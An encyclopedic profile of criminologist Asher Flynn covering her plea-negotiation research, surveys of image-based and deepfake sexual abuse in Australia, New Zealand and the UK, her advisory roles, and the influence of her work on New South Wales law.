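# Asher Flynn: criminologist of image-based and AI-facilitated abuse

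## Who is Asher Flynn, and how did her career develop?

Asher Flynn is an Australian criminologist at Monash University in Melbourne. She first studied the private talks between prosecutors and defence lawyers that end many criminal cases in a guilty plea. She now studies how people use digital technology to harass, control and sexually abuse others, and since about 2020 a growing share of that work has been about images made with artificial intelligence.

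Her work matters to the debate on harms from AI because the harm she studies is already happening, to identifiable people, with tools anyone can find through a search engine. According to *Inside the minds of deepfake abusers* (2025), an article on Monash University's own commentary site, Monash Lens, her team was the first to interview perpetrators of sexualised deepfake abuse about their motives. She had already studied non-consensual sexual imagery for years before AI tools made convincing fakes easy to produce, so she can compare the new abuse with the old. In *A decade of digital harm*, a Monash press release for a lecture she gave in May 2026, she called for "tighter regulation of emerging AI tools" and for digital safety measures in workplaces and education.

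A few terms recur in her research. Plea negotiation, or plea bargaining, means talks between prosecution and defence that lead an accused person to plead guilty in return for concessions. Technology-facilitated abuse is harassment, monitoring, threats, control or sexual harm carried out with digital devices or services. One kind is image-based sexual abuse, which means taking, making or sharing nude or sexual images of a person without consent, or threatening to share them. The press often calls this "revenge pornography", a label that researchers in the field reject. Digitally altered imagery is any image edited, with or without AI, to show a person nude or in a sexual way. Sexualised deepfake abuse means creating or sharing AI-altered nude or sexual images of a person without consent, or threatening to do so. A nudify app turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude image.

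### From doctoral student to professor

Flynn received her doctorate from Monash in 2010. In her thesis, *Secret deals & bargained justice*, she argued that the state of Victoria should write plea bargaining into statute. The criminologist Jude McCulloch supervised the thesis, which went online in 2017. Flynn stayed at Monash, and her 2011 article on controls over prosecutors, *‘Fortunately We in Victoria Are Not in That UK Situation’*, lists her as a lecturer in criminology in the university's School of Political and Social Inquiry.

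By 2018 she was a senior lecturer and directed the university's graduate research program in social and political sciences. Those details come from Capstone Editing, a company that gave her a grant that year to present her research on bystanders to image-based sexual abuse at a workshop in Oñati, Spain.

Her grants show that her research began to shift from plea negotiations to image-based abuse around 2015. From 2014 to 2016 she studied negotiated guilty pleas with Arie Freiberg. In 2015 she joined a project led by Nicola Henry on Australian "revenge pornography" laws, and in 2020 she began one on deepfakes with Campbell Wilson and Jonathan Clough. She and Freiberg returned to the earlier topic in 2019 with a study of victims and plea negotiations, and one of her current doctoral students is researching women's experiences of the process.

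Flynn was an associate professor by June 2021, when Facebook introduced her with that title. She still held it in May 2024, when Monash University (2024) offered her to journalists as an expert on deepfakes. By 4 December 2025, Monash Lens was calling her a professor, so she was promoted between those two dates.

Flynn gave her inaugural professorial lecture, *AI, Deepfakes and Digital Abuse*, at the State Library of Victoria on 21 May 2026. Such public lectures traditionally mark a new chair. On 1 June, she became one of the first 42 Vice-Chancellor's Distinguished Professors at Monash University, her employer. Monash's *Inaugural cohort of Vice-Chancellor’s Distinguished Professors* (2026) describes the title as an honorific for its senior professors "of sustained international pre-eminence in research or education". Deputy vice-chancellors, deans and the heads of overseas campuses nominate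 candidates, and the provost oversees the selection.

### The research centre, the society and the journal

Flynn's largest current commitment is to CEVAW, the Centre of Excellence for the Elimination of Violence Against Women. A government agency that funds university research, the Australian Research Council, supports the centre from 2024 to 2030. Jacqui True, a Monash University professor of gender studies and international relations, leads it. Flynn's Monash staff profile lists her among more than a dozen chief investigators, the researchers responsible for a grant. She leads the centre's workstream on technology-facilitated violence and is deputy lead for research and ethics training. A project in that workstream, on using technology to prevent violence against women, runs from December 2024 to December 2027.

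Some of her newest work is about countries outside Australia. In 2025 she led a project on technology-facilitated violence and young people in Fiji, and the journal *Violence Against Women* has accepted her paper with Tarannum Baigh and Emma Quilty on practitioners in Pacific Island countries.

Flynn's standing among criminologists comes partly from her service to the Australian and New Zealand Society of Criminology (ANZSOC), the region's professional body. She was elected to its executive committee in 2017 as the representative for Victoria, and was vice president by mid-2021. The society promotes study and co-operation in the field. Its statement of purpose, quoted in Charles Sturt University's *New ANZSOC Committee member* (2024), also acknowledges the harm that both countries' criminal justice systems continue to inflict on Indigenous peoples, and commits the society to addressing it.

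She then edited the society's quarterly, the *Journal of Criminology*, as joint editor-in-chief with Rebecca Wickes of Griffith University. The journal publishes theoretical, empirical and policy research, with a particular commitment to Australasia. In *Editorial*, Flynn and Wickes (2023) welcomed readers to their first issue in June 2023, but they probably took over some months earlier. ANZSOC puts their term at three years, and their successors took over in December 2025 and also published their first editorial in the following June issue. ANZSOC's *Journal of Criminology New Editorial Team Share Their Vision* names those successors as Alice Mills, Jodi Death and Michael Chataway. Monash's profile of Flynn still lists her as editor-in-chief, which is out of date.

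The two editors' changes are known mainly from their own account. In ANZSOC's interview *Outgoing Editors-in-Chief of the Journal of Criminology Reflect on Achievements*, Flynn recalled that they inherited very few articles ready to publish and had to solicit work from colleagues, and that they shortened the wait for a decision. Wickes described a firmer policy of rejecting weak papers before peer review. They appointed the journal's first Indigenous associate editor, and theirs was the first editorship to span two institutions. Wickes also complained of AI-generated submissions, which the editors found hard to identify, and thought publishers should take more responsibility for them. Neither gave figures for submissions or decision times, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

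### Advisory posts

Monash's profile credits Flynn with advising two international bodies, a national regulator and two technology companies.

Flynn sits on a United Nations advisory group that is drawing up a shared research agenda for ending technology-facilitated gender-based violence. In 2024, France's gender equality ambassador appointed her to the French foreign ministry's expert panel on the same kind of violence. Monash does not describe what either group has produced or what Flynn contributed.

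The regulator is Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which can order the removal of intimate images posted without consent. Besides advising the commissioner's office, Flynn is running a program for training trainers with Quilty and Baigh in 2025 and 2026, which the office is funding. The office is also listed among CEVAW's partner organisations. These ties give Flynn a direct route into policy, but they also mean that she is not a wholly detached observer of the regulator.

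Bumble, the dating app company, is also on the list, without dates or details. Much more is public about Flynn's role at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Southworth (2021), then head of women's safety at the company, which was still called Facebook, announced the advisory group in *Partnering With Experts to Promote Women’s Safety*. Its twelve members, drawn from nonprofits, activism and universities, would meet every quarter and help the company develop policies, products and programs. The Australian announcement, reprinted in Mumbrella's *Australian representative joins Facebook’s Global Women’s Advisory Panel*, gave a little more detail about the work, which included assessing existing safety tools, commenting on new policies and discussing further options. The national news agency's report on the appointment, published in the Daily Liberal as *Aust academic helps mould FB safety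 policy*, relies heavily on the company's statement.

Monash calls the group Meta's "Global Women's Safety Board", but Meta calls the members "Women's Safety Expert Advisors" in *Women's Safety Partners*. Meta's title is more accurate because the company consults them, but nothing in its description gives them the power to make decisions. The current list has fourteen names, and Flynn is the only member from Australia.

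Neither these Meta announcements nor Monash's profile makes clear whether Meta pays its advisers. The conflict-of-interest declarations in two of her recent papers on deepfakes do not mention the role. In *Sexualized deepfake abuse* (2025), Flynn, Anastasia Powell, Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott declared no potential conflicts and named the Australian Research Council as funder. In Eaton (2026), the same four researchers declared no competing financial interests or personal relationships that could have appeared to influence their work.

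These declarations may well be correct under the journals' rules, particularly if the Meta role is unpaid. But the 2025 paper recommends tighter controls on advertising for deepfake tools, and it quotes an earlier article in which the same team complains that nudify apps advertise freely on Instagram. A reader weighing those recommendations might reasonably want to know that the lead author advises Instagram's owner. The criticism of Instagram counts against any suspicion that the role has made her lenient towards the company.

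### Honours and research money

Flynn's first major prize came from her work on plea negotiation. In 2013, "Bargaining with Defensive Homicide", published in the *Melbourne University Law Review*, won ANZSOC's New Scholar Prize for the best paper by an early-career academic. Defensive homicide was a Victorian offence for people who killed believing they were defending themselves but without reasonable grounds for that belief. ANZSOC's *Award Winners* credits the paper jointly to Flynn and Kate Fitz-Gibbon, but West Virginia University's short biography, *Asher Flynn, Ph.D*, mentions only Flynn.

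Flynn shared her other ANZSOC prize with four co-authors. The society's policing group gave its Outstanding Policing Research Award for 2022 to their paper on how police officers saw the merits and risks of body-worn camera footage in domestic and family violence cases. Zarina Vakhitova was the lead author, and Flynn was listed last. Miles-Johnson reported in *Policing Thematic Group* that the panel was unanimous. The award recognises research that advances policing theory, policy or practice.

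Most of her other honours came from Monash. The Faculty of Arts gave her its early-career research award in 2014, a teaching citation with Mary Iliadis in 2017, and the dean's research impact award in 2018. She was also the first researcher from that faculty to win the Vice-Chancellor's Research Impact Award, for her work on image-based abuse and gender-based violence. The profile gives no year for that award, but Flynn is not among the 2022 to 2025 winners in Monash University's *Awards for Excellence in Research Engagement and Impact*. If that is the same prize under a later name, she won it before 2022.

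The profile also lists eight books and more than 120 other publications, including reports and opinion pieces as well as scholarly articles. Monash says she has "generated" "over $45 million" in research funding during her career, but does not break down the total or explain whether it includes the full value of every grant on which she is an investigator. Counting full grants could make the total much larger than her own share, since CEVAW's budget, for example, funds seven years of work by researchers at several universities under True's leadership.

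Her other grants vary considerably in size and in her role. She leads the Australian Research Council project on sexualised deepfakes, which runs from 2023 to 2027, with Powell, Eaton and Scott as partners. Henry led the council's earlier project on non-consensual imagery, from 2017 to 2021. One of the smaller grants funded a study of how victim-survivors of domestic and family violence experience police body-worn cameras. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Police body-worn camera technology in response to domestic and family violence* records a grant of $67,348 to five investigators, with Iliadis as principal researcher and Deakin University administering the money.

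## What did her early research show about plea negotiation?

Most serious criminal cases in Victoria end without a trial. *Plea Negotiations* (Flynn and Freiberg, 2018) reports that almost 74 per cent of cases handled by the state's Office of Public Prosecutions over the decade to mid-2016 ended in a guilty plea. No public body records how many of those pleas followed a negotiation or what the two sides agreed, and Flynn spent about a decade trying to find out.

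### How a negotiation works

Police often charge a person with several offences for the same conduct, such as both intentionally and recklessly causing an injury, and these charges are the starting point for negotiation between the lawyers. In the Magistrates' Court, which hears the less serious cases without a jury, the prosecutor is a police officer. In the County and Supreme Courts, a solicitor from the Office of Public Prosecutions works with a Crown prosecutor appointed by the Director of Public Prosecutions.

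The defence usually starts negotiations, most often by email. It offers a guilty plea to some of the charges, or to a less serious one, and argues that the evidence will not support the rest. The prosecutor accepts, refuses or makes a counteroffer, and offers can go back and forth several times. Before accepting a plea to lesser charges, a prosecution solicitor needs the approval of a Crown prosecutor or, if someone has died, normally of the Director. A police prosecutor needs approval from a sergeant or senior sergeant.

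The two sides also agree on a summary of the facts, which the court uses in sentencing. The accused then pleads guilty, and the judge or magistrate decides the sentence but is not bound by anything the lawyers agreed. In *Bargaining with Justice*, an article on victims, Flynn adds that a judge may refuse a plea to the altered charges.

Outsiders can see almost nothing of plea negotiation. When Flynn was studying it, Victorian legislation did not define or mention the practice, and the only records were the lawyers' confidential notes. The Australian Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing statistics on guilty pleas in 2005–06, and the Magistrates' Court later dropped them from its annual reports.

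### The argument for statutory control

For her thesis, *Secret deals & bargained justice*, Flynn conducted 57 interviews with 42 people: 19 prosecutors, 11 defence lawyers, seven judges and magistrates, and five policy advisers or government representatives. She also observed 51 people at work, 36 of whom she interviewed. She spent four months of 2007 in the prosecutors' office and Melbourne's criminal courts, watching how lawyers prepared for negotiations.

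Flynn argued for writing plea bargaining into statute, partly because a deal can change both the offence on a person's record and the sentence, yet no outsider reviews the prosecutor's reasons. The prosecutors' office had internal policies on negotiation, but they had no legal force and nobody monitored compliance. She also worried that accused people are under pressure to accept an offer when they cannot afford a trial or may avoid prison by pleading guilty. A defence lawyer may add to that pressure just by explaining the risks of a trial.

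Flynn saw no overt misconduct during her fieldwork, and 30 of the 37 practitioners she interviewed thought prosecutors could be trusted to negotiate properly. Her case therefore rests on the abuses that secrecy could allow and on how secrecy looks to the public. A record of bad deals would be a stronger basis for legislation, but it would be hard to compile, partly because of the secrecy.

For an article published in 2011, which also drew on interviews in London, Flynn asked her participants about the United Kingdom's guidelines for prosecutors. Those guidelines require both sides to sign a written basis for the plea and lodge it with the court. Of 35 Victorians, 29 responded positively. But participants also gave her the main arguments against formal rules, and many insisted that prosecutors needed discretion because every case depended on its own facts.

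None of the Victorian participants supported the part of the guidelines that had required prosecutors to prepare a sentencing document before a key hearing, whether or not a guilty plea seemed likely. Most of the prosecutors and defence lawyers thought this would hinder negotiation. One prosecutor complained that lawyers were already preoccupied with filing forms, and "you can't resolve things if you don't talk". Others feared it would undermine judges' independence, because judges might hesitate to depart from a sentencing range the prosecution had put in writing.

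Eight prosecutors also denied that negotiation put improper pressure on the accused, and one said that an innocent person would never plead guilty. Flynn replied that they had conceded there was pressure and had only claimed it was reasonable, a claim no outsider could check. But she accepted much of the objection to the sentencing paperwork. She recommended against adopting the British guidelines in full, though she still wanted their transparency about why prosecutors had changed the charges.

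### Plea deals for defensive homicide

Her work with the criminologist Kate Fitz-Gibbon applied this argument to the most serious cases. Victoria introduced defensive homicide in November 2005, partly to give women who killed after prolonged family violence an outcome between murder and full self-defence. Flynn and Fitz-Gibbon reported in *Plea Bargaining and Defensive Homicide* that 16 of the 22 convictions up to July 2012 came from guilty pleas. In six of those 16, there appeared to have been no violent exchange, physical or verbal, before the killing.

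Those six cases seem to fit poorly under an offence about misjudged self-defence. But because there were no trials, the full circumstances never became public, so Flynn and Fitz-Gibbon could not tell whether the convictions were too lenient or too harsh. They asked for a public register of plea deals, like the existing counts of guilty pleas.

The government instead moved to abolish the offence of defensive homicide. Monash University's *Serious questions over plea bargaining* notes that the government announced changes after the research came out, but this does not establish that the research caused them. In Deakin University's *Victorian Government proposal to abolish defensive homicide will remove stain* (2013), Fitz-Gibbon welcomed the plan to abolish what she called an "unjust avenue away from murder". Parliament abolished the offence in November 2014.

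Flynn took the other side. In *The Abolition of Defensive Homicide*, Ulbrick, Flynn and Tyson (2016) noted that the offence was also meant for people with cognitive impairments that the mental impairment defence did not cover. In *Why Victoria should rethink the abolition of defensive homicide*, they criticised the "all-or-nothing system" that remained. A later thesis by Farrugia gives their concern some support, finding that abolition, together with prosecutors' charging practices, had at times kept up the pressure on victims of family violence to plead guilty to lesser offences despite good evidence of self-defence.

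### What fifty case files showed

Flynn's thesis had examined whether plea negotiation needed rules, but not how often it happened or what it produced. She took up those questions with Arie Freiberg, an emeritus law professor at Monash who chaired the sentencing advisory councils of Victoria and Tasmania. Victoria Legal Aid, which provides free lawyers to people who qualify, gave them 50 case files with identifying details removed. The files came from its indictable and sexual offence divisions and covered cases that ended between July 2012 and June 2014. No Australian researcher had used such files to study guilty pleas before.

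The Director of Public Prosecutions refused access to prosecution files but allowed some prosecutors to be interviewed. The 48 interviews were with 25 defence lawyers, 13 judicial officers, five police prosecutors and five prosecutors of serious cases. In May 2016, Flynn and Freiberg tested their interim findings at a roundtable of 15 people working in law and policy. Eight of them had already been interviewed, so the roundtable was only a partly independent check.

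In their shorter paper on the study, Flynn and Freiberg concluded that 87 to 100 per cent of guilty pleas resulted from negotiation. The lower figure comes from the files. Three contained nothing about the plea, which left 47. In five of these the accused pleaded guilty without any apparent negotiation over the charges, and in one the prosecution dropped charges for lack of evidence. The other 41 are 87 per cent of the 47. Four of the 41 had changed charges but no record of the talks, so the researchers had to infer a negotiation. Excluding those four gives 37 of 43, or 86 per cent, so the inference barely affects the figure.

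The upper figure is less certain because it comes from interviewees' estimates, and some of them counted even a two-minute phone call as negotiation. The range also leaves out the estimates of prosecutors of serious cases, one of whom put the rate at "at least 50 per cent of cases maybe". Flynn and Freiberg suggest that these prosecutors handled different kinds of cases, or noticed less negotiation because the defence usually starts it.

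On average, the accused faced 6.42 charges before the case was resolved and pleaded guilty to 3.18, so about half (3.24) were withdrawn. This does not mean the punishment was halved. In one case, the accused faced one charge for a burglary committed in order to assault someone and three for the injuries: causing serious injury on purpose, causing it recklessly, and causing a lesser injury on purpose. The defence offered a plea to the reckless charge, arguing that the victim's evidence was unreliable. Prosecutors first refused, then agreed on condition that the accused also admitted criminal damage.

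Four charges had become two, but the injury charges had overlapped from the start. The real concession was dropping the burglary and the claims of intentional harm. In another case, a man faced almost 30 fraud charges, and prosecutors combined repeated frauds on the same investor into single "rolled-up" charges. The court should still learn about each offence from the agreed facts, so this kind of deal may barely change the sentence.

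Earlier research had described three main forms of negotiation, over charges, facts and sentence. Flynn and Freiberg counted 14, and often found several in one agreement.

| What the two sides negotiate | Files | Interviewees who identified it |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing charges | 44 | 95% |
| Substituting a less serious charge | 20 | 95% |
| Rolling similar offences into fewer charges | 14 | 100% |
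| Letting one charge represent a course of conduct | 10 | 95% |
| The summary of facts | 24 | 100% |
| The prosecution's submission on sentence | 5 | 97% |
| A diversion program | 6 | 76% |
| Legal costs | – | 67% |
| Moving the case to another court | 9 | 92% |
| Information from the accused about another matter | 4 | 89% |
| Not pursuing another person | – | 44% |
| Not pursuing the accused for other offences | – | 47% |
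| Protection or financial support for the accused or family | – | 29% |
| Bail | – | 49% |

The paper counts 44 files with withdrawn charges in one place and 42 in its discussion of frequency. The lower figure would match the 41 negotiated cases plus the one in which charges were withdrawn for lack of evidence, but the paper does not explain the higher one. The difference is too small to affect the finding that withdrawing charges was by far the most common concession.

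Sexual offences were among the hardest to settle, and 66 per cent of participants called them the most difficult. From 2008 to 2015, the guilty plea rate in the County Court averaged 45 per cent for sexual offences and 72 per cent for general offences. There are often no lesser charges to plead guilty to, and a guilty plea can put the accused on the sex offender register. High acquittal rates also made a trial seem worth the risk. Homicide and family violence cases were hard to negotiate too.

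The study gave some support to the thesis's concern about pressure. Where an offence carried a mandatory minimum sentence, the accused might plead guilty to a lesser offence to avoid it, even with a strong case that they had not committed the lesser offence either. People without lawyers were at particular risk of agreeing to something they did not understand. Flynn and Freiberg linked the growing number of people without lawyers to cuts in legal aid.

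The figures are a less certain guide to cases beyond these files. All 50 came from one legal aid body, and because all ended in guilty pleas, they cannot show how often negotiations fail. Flynn and Freiberg argue that the files are probably representative because Victoria Legal Aid assists in around 80 per cent of criminal matters. But only four of the 50 cases began in the Magistrates' Court stream, although that court finishes more than 90 per cent of the state's criminal cases. The claim that negotiation is near-universal "at all levels" therefore depends heavily on interviews where that court is concerned.

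By 2018, Flynn's tone had softened and her vocabulary had changed. Most interviewees disliked the word "bargaining", which reminded them of American television, though one preferred "horse trading". The paper uses "plea negotiations" and concludes that this is "not a lawless system, but nor is it perfect". Eight years after the thesis, Victorian legislation still did not officially recognise the practice.

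### Victims and the agreed facts

Victims' one legal entitlement in the process came from section 9 of Victoria's *Victims' Charter Act 2006*, which requires prosecutors to tell them about decisions to drop charges, change them substantially or accept a plea to a lesser offence. Flynn began observing prosecutors soon after the Act took effect, and found that they consistently kept victims informed and often asked for their views first. One prosecutor rang a victim within minutes of receiving an offer, learned that she was unhappy with it, and helped to draft a counteroffer. On three occasions over six weeks, prosecutors could not reach the victim before the plea, but told them the same day.

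These observations are encouraging, but prosecutors knew a researcher was watching, and two admitted in interviews that prosecutors did not always consult victims or give them an explanation. Victims could not veto a deal, or sue if prosecutors ignored the duty.

Flynn saw the rewriting of the facts as a deeper problem, which consultation could not fix either. A judge can consider the harm to a victim only for offences that end in conviction, so a deal may remove part of the victim's experience from the case. Flynn discusses a New South Wales prosecution in which two 16-year-old girls said a group of males had forced them into a car and produced a knife. In the agreed facts, the girls had gone willingly and there was no knife. After an outcry over this and another case, New South Wales required prosecutors to record changes to the facts and the reasons for them. Victoria had no equivalent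 rule when Flynn wrote.

She had not interviewed victims, citing ethics, time and cost, but wrote that future research should include their voices. For *Victims and Plea Negotiations* (2020), she and Freiberg asked victims about their experiences and possible reforms. In an endorsement on the publisher's page, the law professor Kathy Laster quotes one victim who felt like "a fringe dweller" in the process and another who wanted justice to be "felt to be done".

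In her later research on police body-worn cameras, Flynn also asked victim-survivors about their experiences. She continued to prefer interviewing insiders. In the 2011 article, she had explained that interviews could reveal the gap between what policy required and what people did. For her work on sexualised deepfakes, she interviewed insiders including perpetrators.

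## How did she come to study image-based sexual abuse, and what did the surveys find?

Flynn was still studying plea negotiations with Freiberg when she began researching image-based abuse. Nicola Henry, then at La Trobe University in Melbourne, and Anastasia Powell, of the city's RMIT University, had already researched sexual violence and digital technology together for several years. In a survey they ran in 2014, one in ten Australians said that someone had distributed a nude or semi-nude image of them without permission. But the survey covered too many kinds of online harassment to examine any of them in depth. Flynn joined Henry and Powell for a pilot study at La Trobe that focused only on image-based abuse.

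Two larger projects followed, both led by Henry. The first, from 2015 to 2017, examined how well Australian criminal law dealt with the problem. The researchers compared offences in Australia and overseas and ran a national survey. According to Henry, Flynn and Powell's *Responding to ‘revenge pornography’* (2019), they also held 44 interviews with 52 people working in law, policy and victim support. Flynn had done similar interviews with prosecutors and defence lawyers for years.

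The second, the Australian Research Council project, extended the survey to New Zealand and the United Kingdom and added interviews with victims. Powell was lead author of the two main papers on the survey, which she wrote with Flynn, Sarah McCook and Adrian Scott, a psychologist at Goldsmiths, University of London, who had also studied how people blame victims of "revenge pornography". Clare McGlynn, a law professor at Durham University, contributed a theory of what forms of image-based sexual abuse have in common and worked on the British interviews.

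### Why the name changed

In September 2015, Henry, Powell and Flynn told a New South Wales parliamentary inquiry that "revenge pornography" was a misnomer (*Submission to the NSW Standing Committee on Law and Justice*). Some perpetrators want money, notoriety or sexual gratification, and calling the images pornography may offend the people in them. They also disliked "non-consensual sexting", because it draws attention to what the victim did. The term they used then was "image-based sexual exploitation".

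By 2017 they had switched to "image-based abuse" or "image-based sexual abuse", and credited McGlynn and Erika Rackley, another British law professor, with leading the change in language. McGlynn had presented part of the theory behind the term in February 2016, at a Monash conference that Flynn organised with Henry and Powell.

McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton made the full argument a year later in *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'* (2017). They borrowed the idea of a continuum from the sociologist Liz Kelly, who used it in 1988 to describe sexual violence. Kelly meant that different acts share a basic character and shade into one another without clear borders. McGlynn and colleagues first put a range of practices on one continuum, including secret filming, "upskirting" (photographing up a person's clothes), sexual extortion, faked images and the sharing of pictures by a former partner. They then placed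 that whole group on a wider continuum with other sexual violence.

The argument matters for lawmaking because legislators tend to ban one practice and leave out related ones. The voyeurism offence in England and Wales, for example, required a motive of sexual gratification, so someone who secretly filmed a person to make money or impress friends could fall outside it, although the victim's experience might be much the same.

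McGlynn and colleagues also counted gender as part of the common character, with mostly female victims and mostly male perpetrators. They relied on police and helpline records, such as those from one English police area where 37 of 44 complainants were women. Such records are a poor guide to who is victimised because they show who seeks help, and the Australian surveys later produced different results.

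As Flynn's group uses the new term, sharing or threatening to share an image counts as abuse whatever the motive, even if the person agreed to the original picture. In *Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'*, Henry, Powell and Flynn (2017) give the example of a Sydney nurse who photographed the genitals of an anaesthetised patient. The patient suspected that the nurse wanted to ridicule her body. The term "revenge pornography" hardly fits this case, which involved no former partner and perhaps no sexual motive.

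### The first national survey

*Not Just 'Revenge Pornography'* reported on a 2016 online survey of 4,274 Australians aged 16 to 49. Of those surveyed, 23 per cent had experienced image-based abuse, which was rounded down to one in five in the headline finding.

Women (22 per cent) and men (23 per cent) reported it at about the same rate. Earlier evidence had suggested that it mostly affected women. In their 2015 submission, the three researchers had cited an American survey of volunteers in which 90 per cent were women, and a British helpline where women made up 75 per cent of those seeking help. They had warned that neither was a reliable measure of prevalence.

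Women and men differed more in the circumstances of the abuse. Among victims, 39 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men named a partner or former partner as the perpetrator. Among those whose image had been taken without consent, 32 per cent of women and 23 per cent of men were very or extremely afraid for their safety. Men were also more likely than women to admit to abusing others (13.7 per cent against 7.4 per cent).

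Some groups reported far more abuse than others. Among Indigenous respondents the rate was 50 per cent, compared with 22 per cent among other respondents. Among people who needed help with daily activities, movement or communication, it was 56 per cent, compared with 18 per cent among those who did not. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents also reported more abuse than heterosexual respondents. Henry and colleagues called the need to look "beyond a gender analysis" the most important lesson of the research.

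Henry and colleagues also measured psychological distress with a standard ten-question scale. Of those who had received threats, 80 per cent scored at a level consistent with moderate to severe depression or anxiety, a higher share than among people whose images someone had taken or shared. They took this as evidence of serious harm, and it may well be, but a survey taken at one time cannot show how much of the distress came from the abuse and how much was there before.

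Four in five respondents wanted sharing intimate images without permission to be a crime, but 70 per cent also agreed that people should know better than to take nude selfies, even if they never send them.

### The survey of three countries

In 2019 the team ran a similar survey with people aged 16 to 64 in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. Qualtrics Panels, which supplies survey participants, sent 64,241 invitations, and the final sample was 6,109 people, about 2,000 in each country. Quotas kept the sample close to census figures for age and gender.

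In *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, Powell, Scott and colleagues surveyed people about the taking of images, the sharing of images, and threats. For each, they described ten kinds of image and asked whether this had happened to the person without their consent since they were 16. They counted anyone who answered yes to at least one of the 30 questions as a victim. The questions about perpetration had the same form but covered nine kinds of image.

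| | Australians aged 16–49, 2016 | Australians aged 16–64, 2019 | All three countries, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone took or created an image | 20% | 31.1% | 33.2% |
| Someone shared an image | 11% | 19.4% | 20.9% |
| Someone threatened to share an image | 9% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Any of these | 23% | 35.2% | 37.7% |
| Admitted doing any of these to someone else | 10% | 16.2% | 17.5% |

More than one in three people had therefore experienced at least one form of the abuse, and about one in six admitted to committing it. Powell, Scott and colleagues twice write in *Perpetration of image-based sexual abuse* that "one in three" had perpetrated it, which contradicts their own results and must be a mistake.

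RMIT announced that image-based abuse in Australia was increasing. The two surveys are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because both asked whether people had ever experienced such abuse. For that lifetime figure to rise from 23 to 35 per cent in three years, roughly one in six people who had never been victims would have had to become victims. The second survey also included people in their fifties and early sixties, which should have lowered the figure, since older respondents reported less abuse. Some of the increase may be real, but two samples of online volunteers can differ for other reasons.

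Women and men again reported similar rates of victimisation (38.1 and 37.4 per cent). Men were more likely to say that someone had shared an image of them (24.1 against 18.0 per cent) or threatened to (20.6 against 16.9 per cent), although the researchers describe these differences as very small. The gap in perpetration was wider, with 22.3 per cent of men and 13.1 per cent of women admitting to at least one act.

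The survey also asked victims about their most significant experience. Among women, 77 per cent said the perpetrator was male. Among men, 50 per cent named a female perpetrator and 43 per cent a male one, so the victimisation paper's discussion wrongly states that men were most likely to be victimised by other men.

Women were more likely to describe other abuse by the same person. Twenty-two per cent of women and 15 per cent of men said the perpetrator had also tried to limit or control them, and 12 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men said the perpetrator had made them fear for their safety. These figures are the survey's best support for treating the abuse as gendered, even though the totals for women and men were equal. However, they come from follow-up questions that only about 960 of the 2,306 victims completed.

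The sample has other weaknesses. Only 9.5 per cent of those invited took part, and they knew the survey was about sex, technology and relationships, which may have attracted people with more to report. But the survey could also have undercounted abuse, because nobody can report an image they have never discovered and some perpetrators will not admit what they did.

Of the 536 people who admitted threatening to share someone's image, 505 said they had also been victims. Powell and colleagues suggest that some of this abuse may be retaliation. Careless answering could produce the same pattern, since anyone who clicks "yes" to every question is counted as both a victim and a perpetrator. When the behaviour is uncommon, even a few such respondents would affect the results, and readers cannot separate the two explanations using the published figures.

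### The interviews and the 2020 book

The surveys give little sense of what the abuse is like, so the team also interviewed victims. Flynn, Henry, McGlynn, Powell, Scott and others drew on both the interviews and the survey in their 2020 book, *Image-based Sexual Abuse*.

For the British part of this work, McGlynn and her co-authors interviewed 25 victim-survivors and more than 25 other people over six months in 2018, including police, lawyers, policymakers and staff of survivor organisations. In *Shattering Lives and Myths*, McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson argue that control and misogyny motivate perpetrators. They describe the harm to victims as "social rupture", meaning that the abuse can overturn a person's life and relationships. They also found the police response informal and ineffective.

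The interviews give a much darker and more gendered picture than the survey totals, but the two are compatible. A yes in the survey could refer to an incident that hardly troubled the person, while people who agree to a long interview have probably suffered badly. The interviews show how severe the abuse can be, but not how often it is that severe.

Flynn led a paper on victim-blaming, in which she, Cama and colleagues combined the survey's questions about attitudes with interviews of 43 stakeholders in the three countries.

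### Wider studies of abuse through technology

From 2020, Flynn and Powell widened their research to technology-facilitated abuse as a whole. They worked with Sophie Hindes on a national study of the general population, and later with Lisa Wheildon on sexual harassment at work. Australia's National Research Organisation for Women's Safety and the federal Department of Social Services funded both projects.

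Monash University reports that Flynn's research found one in two Australian adults had experienced technology-facilitated abuse and one in four had perpetrated it. In the workplace study, one in seven admitted to using technology to harass someone. Flynn sees a "profound disconnect" in these findings, because people recognise such behaviour as harmful but do not acknowledge their own.

Figures like these depend heavily on what the researchers count. Technology-facilitated abuse can mean anything from an offensive message to years of covert tracking by a former partner. If one experience of any kind, at any time in life, makes a person a victim, adding behaviours to the list can only raise the total. In the survey of three countries, for example, 37.7 per cent of respondents had experienced at least one of the three acts, but only 14.1 per cent had experienced all three.

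Powell and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a review in which individual studies found rates of image-based abuse from 1.1 to 24.1 per cent, partly because they defined and measured it differently. The review pooled the few comparable studies and estimated rates of 17.6 per cent for images created without consent, 8.8 per cent for sharing and 7.2 per cent for threats. Two of the three studies behind those averages came from Henry, Powell or Flynn, so the averages are hardly an independent check.

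Still, there is a good case for a broad definition. The group began its work because narrow definitions left out people the law ought to protect, and many of the acts on its lists are now crimes. "One in two" is a reasonable estimate of how many people have ever experienced such behaviour, but not of the share of Australians who have suffered serious or lasting abuse.

### Did the research change the law?

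Monash University says Flynn's research informed laws on image-based sexual abuse in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Parliamentary records support the claim about Australia, with some qualifications.

The evidence is best for New South Wales. In their 2015 submission, Henry, Powell and Flynn asked the state to create specific criminal offences that recognised faked images and a range of motives. They made another joint submission when the government consulted the public in late 2016. Legal scholars who later studied the process credited that second submission and one from McGlynn with shaping what the law covered and how it was drafted.

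The state's attorney general, Mark Speakman, introduced the bill on 24 May 2017. In his speech, printed in NSW Parliament's *Crimes Amendment (Intimate Images) Bill 2017* (2017), he cited the one-in-five figure and named all three researchers, though he wrongly placed Flynn at RMIT. Existing offences of secret filming applied only when the motive was sexual. Speakman said RMIT's research had confirmed that people do this for many reasons, and he used it to justify a new recording offence that did not require a sexual motive. The bill also covered sharing, threats and altered images. It received assent on 27 June, according to the legal magazine LSJ.

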